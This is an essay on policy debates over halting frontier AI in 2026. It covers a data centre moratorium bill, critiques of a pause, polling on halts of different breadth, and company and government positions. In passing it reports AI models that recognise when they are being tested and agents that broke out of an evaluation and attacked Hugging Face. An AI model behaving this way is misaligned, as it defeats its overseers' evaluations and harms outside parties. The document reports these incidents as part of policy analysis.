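In a separate essay, *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he expects only a narrow window between a public too unconcerned to demand serious action and one so alarmed that removing advanced chips seems moderate. Many people who don't fear extinction still worry about losing their jobs, or about who would control powerful AI. They may also find "stop" easier to understand and trust than a technical scheme run by experts. If he is right, a moderate halt might never be what the public wants. But the essay offers no polling to support this, and sceptical readers replied that public disapproval seldom stops a technology that promises large profits and military power.

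David Manheim, who largely agrees with Krueger, rejects the choice between a treaty and domestic regulation in *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*. He argues that domestic law can deal with fraud, discrimination and liability, while only a treaty can restrain a race between countries. Krueger replied that he had not meant to set the two against each other. He thinks a stop is probably needed before any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because countries could then regulate without fear of falling behind.

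### The data centre moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the Senate on 25 March, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. The moratorium would stop anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre from the day it became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, even if nobody uses them for AI.

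The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the gains from AI, through measures to prevent job losses and spread the wealth
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs
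- affected communities can approve or reject new data centres.

Finke argues that a condition for relaxing a halt should reflect whether the risks that justified it have fallen. By that standard, these conditions fit the danger from superintelligence poorly. Only the product review addresses it directly, and a company could avoid that review by using a powerful model only internally. Congress could therefore lift the moratorium while the main danger remained. The moratorium could also continue because of electricity prices even after researchers had made AI safe, although a later Congress could repeal it.

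The bill would also forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, presents this as a way to promote global coordination on AI safety. The ban would probably cut off most American allies at first, since few countries could meet so many conditions at once.

Limiting data centre construction is an imprecise way to limit models because it does not restrict training. A company could move chips from serving customers to training, and the largest existing data centres already have room for many big training runs. Better algorithms would also weaken a construction limit, as they weaken a compute cap. Yet the bill would stop a hospital group from building a large data centre just to run existing models.

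The bill does not define "upgrading". If replacing old chips with newer ones counts as an upgrade, American computing power would start to shrink within a few years as chips wore out. If it does not, companies could keep adding computing power in their existing buildings.

### Leicht's case against a broad halt

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea behind the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China."

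In *Press Play To Continue*, published soon afterwards, Anton Leicht argued that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. Its supporters came mainly from the populist left and right, and ideas that unite Sanders and Hawley have rarely become law. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Leicht expected moderates to condemn the moratorium as an easy way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to technology.

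He was more worried that it might pass. The coalition would have to include people concerned about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, all of whom have stronger lobbies than people concerned about extinction. In the trade-offs, safety advocates might get a pause but lose the export ban or the limits on internal development. The conditions in S. 4214 give his worry some support. A broad halt can attract more groups than a narrow one, but each group will want its own concern settled before the halt ends.

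Leicht's main objection is that a pause only works with an enforceable international treaty, which is the hardest part to achieve. Legislators who wanted a victory before the presidential primaries would pass the domestic ban and leave the treaty for later. Chips, investment and researchers would gradually move abroad, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy. He thinks the export ban would not prevent this, because supply chains can move too. He would rather start with transparency rules and independent audits, and add targeted restrictions once those revealed specific problems.

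Events since March have gone partly against him. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium the same week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On 17 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Support has therefore spread beyond the party's fringe, though the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January and President Trump could veto it.

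Leicht's expectation that moderates would prefer something milder has been more accurate. By September, the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

### Who would lose money

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that opposes the bill, says American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. These figures overstate what a construction ban would put at risk, because they cover every kind of data centre and existing ones could stay open. The larger loss would be future growth, and Leicht thinks a construction ban would crash the AI market.

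Different versions of a frontier halt would hurt different businesses. A freeze would hit the leading AI developers hardest, while Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing models. A construction ban would hurt Nvidia, builders and electricity suppliers. Owners of existing data centres might gain, however, because they could charge more for scarce computing power.

Dismantling the supply chain would hurt all of them and extend the losses to Europe and Asia. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML makes about 60 of its most advanced machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each, which implies annual sales of $12 billion to $24 billion. Krueger's buyouts might soften the opposition, but he puts investment in AI hardware at trillions of dollars, so compensation would be very expensive. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully to remove export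 controls on its chips. Those controls threatened its business much less than any of these halts would.

### Would a halt starve alignment research?

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, one critic argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous by depriving alignment researchers of models to study. Researchers make progress by building a system, seeing how it misbehaves and correcting it. The critic thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers who could use nothing stronger would have little left to correct. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had relied on theory and toy experiments, and the critic considered most of that work a failure.

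The critic also thought that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, had made models both better behaved and more useful, so a rule against more capable models would block some safety work too.

Part of this objection has weakened since 2023. A freeze now would leave researchers with models that are far more capable than GPT-4 and have serious unsolved problems. Some recognise when they are being tested, and some broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Researchers could spend years studying these failures. The lessons might still not apply to stronger models, and nobody could find out until the freeze ended.

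Gan's model assumes that safety research continues at a steady rate through a pause, and that each year of it cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it was. Five years would cut the danger to less than 1 per cent. That is hard to believe if researchers can work only with existing models, and much smaller gains would weaken the case for a long freeze.

Like other opponents of a pause, the critic expected capabilities to jump when it ended, because ten years of chip improvements would make AI systems at least 16 times faster. Most proposals in 2023 did not restrict hardware research. S. 4214 would restrict new data centres but not chip design, so it would reduce this danger without removing it. Krueger's plan targets the chips themselves.

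The alignment objection is weakest against a construction ban, because researchers could still study both existing and new models. It is strongest against dismantling the supply chain. That would give researchers more time than any other halt, but they could hardly run today's best models without large numbers of advanced chips, and much of their work would return to theory and small experiments.

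## How public support changes with the scope of the halt

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

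People who dislike the pace of AI development may still want very different things, from stricter safety tests to a stop to all frontier work. Support for particular halts ranges from 21 to 82 per cent across polls, mostly because pollsters ask the question differently. In the one poll where they asked about a narrow and a broad halt in the same way, support for the narrow one was only slightly higher.

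### Polls on stopping superintelligence

The highest figure comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 per cent disagreed.

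This is a lenient version of a superintelligence-only prohibition, because companies could go ahead once they had shown they could control the system. The statement was also easy to accept, since respondents had no rival policy to choose and people tend to agree with survey statements unless they have a reason not to. Two other statements, one about a guaranteed off switch and one about Congress addressing the risk of losing control, got 86 and 84 per cent agreement. The three results are so close that they may all measure a general wish to keep AI under control rather than support for any particular law.

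The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, gave respondents more options. Its polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the share who said "never" at 30 per cent. The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent, so fewer than a third of Americans held exactly its position in 2025, although some of the others might accept a permanent ban that a later Congress could repeal.

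Bryson Gillette defined superhuman AI strictly, as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", whereas the bill as introduced covers systems that exceed people across most domains. Respondents also read a description of the technology and rated arguments for and against it before giving their opinion, so they knew much more than a voter who heard about a ban in a campaign advertisement would.

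Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The question combined the two main policies that Sanders and Casar had announced a week earlier, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some supporters may have wanted only the ban and others only the pause, so the result does not measure support for either policy alone. It does suggest that a superintelligence ban can remain popular when a pause is added.

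### Polls on pausing frontier AI

Public First, a London research firm, asked about a pause alone in a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language outlet. Respondents could say either that AI was already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits.

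Between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause, with the lowest support in Germany and the highest in Britain, and between 31 and 40 per cent chose to continue. In most of the countries, those choosing the pause were the largest group but not a majority, although Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes them as one. Britain's 50.8 per cent is within the margin of error of half. In the United States, where the sample was 2,064 adults, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The remaining 22 per cent did not know, a large enough group that a campaign could change the result.

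The timing probably raised support for the pause. Amodei had published his first essay on pacing the day before fieldwork began, and several AI researchers had just warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The figure for superhuman AI was the same, but this does not establish that breadth makes no difference, because the questions were asked differently. People had to choose a single position on superhuman AI, whereas they rated the pause as one of several approaches and could support as many as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73 per cent, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both a pause and a policy under which development continues.

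Support for stopping falls when people can choose to slow down instead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, American adults chose from four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted to slow development and very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

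Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is compatible with the 48 per cent that Public First found in the United States. If everyone in the 30 per cent would choose a pause over continuing, fewer than four in ten of the people who wanted to slow down would have to make the same choice for the total to reach 48 per cent.

| Proposal | Poll | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Disagree | 82% to 8% |
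| No superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | More permissive positions | 64% in favour |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Oppose | 68% to 25% |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Rated separately | 64% in favour |
| Pause because AI is already good enough | Public First (US sample), September 2026 | Continue for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
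| Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slow down, or two other options | 30%, against 47% for slowing down |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |

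The table lists the questions roughly from the narrowest halt to the broadest. None of them mentions a compute cap, and a poll probably couldn't get meaningful answers about a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The results therefore show support for the aim of a halt more than for the rule that would enforce it.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The last two rows of the table describe the same kind of halt, a frontier halt that would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this halt to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. Changing the alternative to mandatory safety and security standards cut support for the halt by 42 points, to 21 per cent.

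The standards were attractive partly because they were meant to prevent the same disasters. Companies would have to add safeguards to their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. A voter who believed these safeguards would work would have little reason to give up more powerful AI as well. Someone who thought that nobody knew how to make them work might choose differently, but the published description of the question does not mention that possibility.

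One question asked whether people agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait, and 82 per cent did. The other made them choose between two policies, and 21 per cent chose a ban on more powerful systems over standards. Because the questions differ in form, the gap between these figures does not measure how much support a halt loses as it gets broader. If the same people answered both, at least 48 per cent wanted smarter-than-human AI to wait and also preferred standards to a ban. These views are consistent, since a standard could require companies to show that they can control their systems.

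The institute found the same effect with data centres. Voters favoured banning a local data centre by 57 per cent to 21 if it would operate without any AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent accepted the data centre. The regulated data centre beat an unregulated one by 73 per cent to 6, but in that question people could not refuse both.

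The institute's director, Daniel Colson, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, he said that voters did not see stopping AI as an option, but also thought it risky to give industry free rein, and wanted a third way. An organisation with that view might write questions that favour the middle option. Still, pollsters that don't campaign on the issue have found much the same. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them.

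These results count against David Krueger's prediction that the public would move quickly from indifference to wanting advanced chips removed, with little support for anything in between. By September 2026 the public had heard about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and 38 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but slowing down was still more popular than stopping. Krueger may still be right if a more serious incident occurs, but so far most people hold the moderate position.

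In Congress, a halt competes with the same moderate position. The AI Policy Institute's 63 per cent is relevant only if legislators must choose between a halt and doing nothing. Once someone introduces a bill for mandatory standards, the 21 per cent is a better guide, and many politicians would rather support standards.

### Falling behind China

The argument opponents often make, that a halt would let China take the lead, has done little to reduce support for safety rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

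Other pollsters have mentioned foreign competition directly. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

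But none of these questions were about a halt, and a careful approach is easier to support than a complete stop. Many people may also expect to have both safety and American leadership. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both the safety rules and the lead. A halt in the United States alone would force them to choose between the two once China caught up.

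Public First came closer to testing that choice by asking people whether their country should accept falling behind others if that meant developing AI more safely. In both Canada and Britain, 53 per cent said yes, and in Britain this was slightly more than the share who wanted a pause. Mentioning the prospect of falling behind evidently did not turn many British voters against caution. But neither country leads in frontier AI, so their voters had less to lose than Americans.

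Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were more worried about the United States falling behind in AI, and almost half said it should not let that happen even if staying ahead meant taking risks. They were nearly evenly divided on a pause, with 44 per cent for it and 40 per cent for continuing. Among Kamala Harris voters, 58 per cent wanted a pause and 28 per cent wanted to continue.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found a similar division. It reported that 43 per cent of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners and 34 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. This makes the argument about China stronger in the Senate than the national averages suggest, because a bill that needs 60 votes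 needs some Republicans.

None of these pollsters asked separate groups about the same halt with and without a mention of China, so they cannot say how much the mention lowers support. They also did not ask Americans about a halt that would bind China too. The nearest equivalent is an AI Policy Institute poll that TIME reported in 2024. Half of the voters polled wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. If that pattern still holds, an international halt would be more popular than an American one, even though it would cover much more territory.

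### How much voters care

A politician who ignores a popular policy risks little if voters have other priorities. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 40 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent to address AI regulation and 37 per cent said very urgent. But people can call many issues urgent at once, and respondents did not have to rank AI against prices or health care. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that they would vote on it themselves.

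Public concern about the pace of AI also predates Congress's current interest. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) includes an August 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow down AI development, but Congress did not respond with a halt. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC figure seven months later was 64 per cent. The questions differ slightly, but the summer's incidents do not seem to have made many more people think AI was moving too fast.

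They may have made the subject harder for politicians to avoid. Even so, in August several potential Democratic presidential candidates declined to back a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Voters have been more decisive about data centres. At the November 2026 midterms, US communities voted on roughly 45 ballot measures about them, and about 33 restrictive measures passed. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) takes these figures from tracking cited by Tom's Hardware. Unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences for the people who cast them. But they are weak evidence of national opinion because a town is most likely to hold such a vote when a developer wants to build there.

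Landes reports that the main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, not opposition to AI research. Earlier polls support this. In Quinnipiac's March survey of 1,397 adults, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Their reasons included electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, only 14 per cent named negative views of AI itself as their top concern.

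People with these concerns might support Sanders's national moratorium on data centres without wanting to slow AI. They would stop supporting it if companies paid for their own power and used less water, or if the next data centre went to another county. A superintelligence ban would not address their concerns, since a company could still build a data centre next door to run ordinary chatbots.

Safety concerns probably play some part too. When the AI Policy Institute added safeguards to its hypothetical data centre, support for a ban fell by 19 points. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not electricity or water. Some people may have objected to AI without rules, or they may have welcomed any compromise.

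### Are narrower halts more popular?

The best evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which Bryson Gillette asked one question about superhuman AI and another about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. A halt on expert-level AI is broader because it would stop developers earlier. Both questions offered the same answers, so comparing them avoids the differences in format that undermine most other comparisons.

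| Position or group | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| Total who would stop or delay it | 64% | 57% |
| Total among people who know most about AI | 72% | 71% |
| Total among people who know least about AI | 49% | 45% |

The narrower halt, which covered only superhuman AI, was seven points more popular overall and 13 points more popular as a permanent ban. Some of the gap may come from asking the same people about both halts, since they could have changed their second answer to show that they saw a difference. People who scored highest on a test of knowledge about current AI capabilities hardly distinguished between the two halts. They may have expected AI to automate experts' work shortly before becoming superhuman, which would make the two halts similar in scope.

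Narrow halts may also divide the parties less. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted smarter-than-human AI to be delayed. Data for Progress found a nine-point gap on its combined proposal, which 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported. In Public First's poll, Harris voters were 14 points more supportive of a general pause than Trump voters were. The comparison is rough, because Public First sorted people by past vote and the others by party, and because the parties can't differ much on a statement that almost everyone accepts. If the pattern is real, the smaller partisan gap would help a narrow bill in the Senate more than a seven-point lead among the public would.

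Polls also give reasons to expect a broad halt to do well. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was highly important for the government to protect workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop someone from using today's models for fraud or an employer from replacing staff with them. Voters with these worries might prefer a broader halt, or they might prefer rules on fraud and employment.

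A survey experiment could settle much of this by randomly varying what the halt forbids while describing the same penalties, duration and alternative to everyone. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between 64 and 57 per cent would be about 4.3 points, small enough to detect the gap. Splitting an ordinary poll of 1,000 people between four kinds of halt would give a margin of about 8.5 points, which is too large. None of these polls randomly varied a halt's breadth. The AI Policy Institute ran split-sample experiments on the wording of several questions, but those questions were about government oversight, where support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions.

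So far, the evidence that narrower halts are more popular is weak. In one American poll from 2025, commissioned by a group that campaigns on the issue, the narrower halt had a seven-point advantage. That is much smaller than the 42 points a frontier halt lost when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead. Nobody in these polls had to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on superintelligence alone. Supporters of a narrow ban would need voters to prefer it to standards, because a legislator who is willing to regulate AI can always propose standards. A superintelligence ban has the advantage of leaving today's products alone, but its supporters would have to convince voters that standards could not control a superintelligence.

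## Which companies, legislators and governments back each scope

Poll respondents give up nothing by supporting a halt, but AI companies could lose the products they expect to sell next, and governments could lose a military advantage. In early December 2026, the firmest support for a halt came from a few legislators and the signatories of open letters. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow development without stopping it, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little more than general principles.

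### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute organised the two best-known appeals. In March 2023, signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In October 2025, signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

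The 2025 prohibition forbids much less than the 2023 pause but could last far longer. The pause could have ended after six months without anyone having to prove anything, while the prohibition has no end date. The pause would have made any company working on a successor to GPT-4 stop at once, but the prohibition would have stopped an existing project in 2025 only if it was about to produce superintelligence.

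The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both appeals, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. New signatories to the second included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent figures on the American right.

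Hinton is the most informative case because he explained why he had not signed in 2023. He did not want to criticise Google while he worked there, and after he resigned that spring he said that China would not stop even if Americans did. His resignation removed the first reason, but the second applies to a ban on superintelligence at least as much as to a six-month pause, so the narrower wording did not obviously resolve it.

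Timing is probably a large part of the explanation for Bannon and Beck. In March 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only four months, and few politicians or broadcasters had taken a position on AI. The narrower wording may have mattered more to Mullen, because a former military leader could oppose uncontrollable AI without asking the armed forces to give up better software.

Elon Musk, by contrast, signed the broad appeal in 2023 but not the narrow one in 2025. In between, he launched the AI company xAI. If breadth were the main obstacle, he should have found the narrow appeal easier to sign. Changes in people's jobs and in the prominence of AI explain the signatures better than the wording does, though the wording may also have mattered.

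### What the companies say about stopping

AI executives now prefer the term "pacing". Industry employees used it in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title.

Amodei opposes a stop or a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. An agreement that also bound China would address only the first reason, which is presumably why he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but the company would make that judgement itself.

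Anthropic's lobbying has been less favourable to regulation than Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now promises to make legislation based on his principles a top priority. Bullock proposes writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

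OpenAI has moved closer to the 2025 statement. In November 2025, it said nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A year later, it said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. Its requirement of human control now covers building superintelligence as well as deploying it.

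This still falls short of supporting the ban in the 2025 statement, which would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI under standards that companies share. In September, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

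Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the most favourable statement about a halt of anyone at Google. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This is a weak commitment, because Google would not have to do anything until all its rivals had agreed.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they were, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes these warnings but does not report him calling for a ban.

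Musk's warnings are at least as stark. In his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders quoted him saying that people are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Musk also endorsed Amodei's September essay, posting "Dario is right". But Amodei expressly rejected halting training in that essay, so Musk's endorsement does not suggest that xAI would accept a halt.

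### The cost of pausing alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some of their own work, and OpenAI has complained that this puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone bears all of that disadvantage, while everyone shares any reduction in risk. Its rivals may use the time to catch up, which could cancel some of that reduction.

Neither company has published a figure for what it lost. Amodei argues that caution also brings commercial benefits. Anthropic asks new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says competitors then become much more interested in that practice. This may persuade competitors to adopt measures that demand little of them, such as admitting outside evaluators. It is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up a year of development, since it could gain far more by continuing.

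The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt frontier work for weeks and then resume, but they provide little evidence about a halt of several years. News coverage can make the pauses sound broader than they are. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, when the company had only postponed the main training stage for one model.

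If companies slowed down together, they would share the burden, but an agreement between competitors to restrict development might break antitrust law. Altman says companies can start on measures such as independent auditors without an antitrust exemption. He sees international coordination as the clearest case for government help, according to The Free Press Journal. A law that applied to every American developer would avoid the antitrust problem and most of the competitive disadvantage at home, but it would not stop a Chinese company from continuing.

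### Legislators in Washington and London

In early September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain moved to ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems would escape human control. The American bill began on the left, with Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for both the bill's pause on advanced AI and its ban on superintelligence, and said that Congress should not wait until 2027.

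Others who take the danger seriously have not gone as far as the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for a "more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on inspections and safety standards. According to Roll Call, Casar said that critics, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

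These critics care about who else would have to stop. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. But the American pause would begin first, and the sponsors would have to persuade Congress to accept that.

In his speech on 2 December, Sanders compared AI to unsafe toys and unsafe restaurant food, which governments already keep off the market. He said voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to limit or suspend data centre construction. The tracking that Landes cites shows less one-sided results. Whichever figures are right, votes on data centres are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

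Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers after winning the November midterms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes Republican losses, particularly in agricultural states. The new majority can choose committee chairs, hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. But it will need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and, if every member votes, 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes to override a veto.

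The midterms have therefore improved the bill's chance of a hearing much more than its chance of becoming law. Several Democrats who might run for president declined to back a pause in August, so even the Democrats may not be united. The most plausible route to a law before 2029 is for Trump to change his mind, perhaps after another serious incident.

Sobel belongs to the governing Labour Party but is not a minister, and bills from ordinary members of Parliament rarely become law unless the government gives them time and support. If the government did back his bill, it would be easier to pass than the American one, because a prime minister with a majority does not need opposition votes. Britain is home to Google DeepMind but few other frontier developers, so a British ban would matter mainly as a first step towards a coalition of countries.

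### The Trump administration

Trump has rejected both domestic and international brakes on AI. In September, he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it, and a few days later he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments were quietly discussing guardrails in the same week.

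On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not forbid any class of AI development, so companies could sign it without accepting a halt of any breadth. It matters to a halt mainly because auditors might later supply some of the evidence a regulator would need.

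By November, Trump had softened his language. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A frontier halt would almost certainly fail this test. A ban on superintelligence would not remove any current products, but it could still reduce the value of companies whose investors expect them to build it.

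### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade negotiations gives each side something to trade for safety measures, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks.

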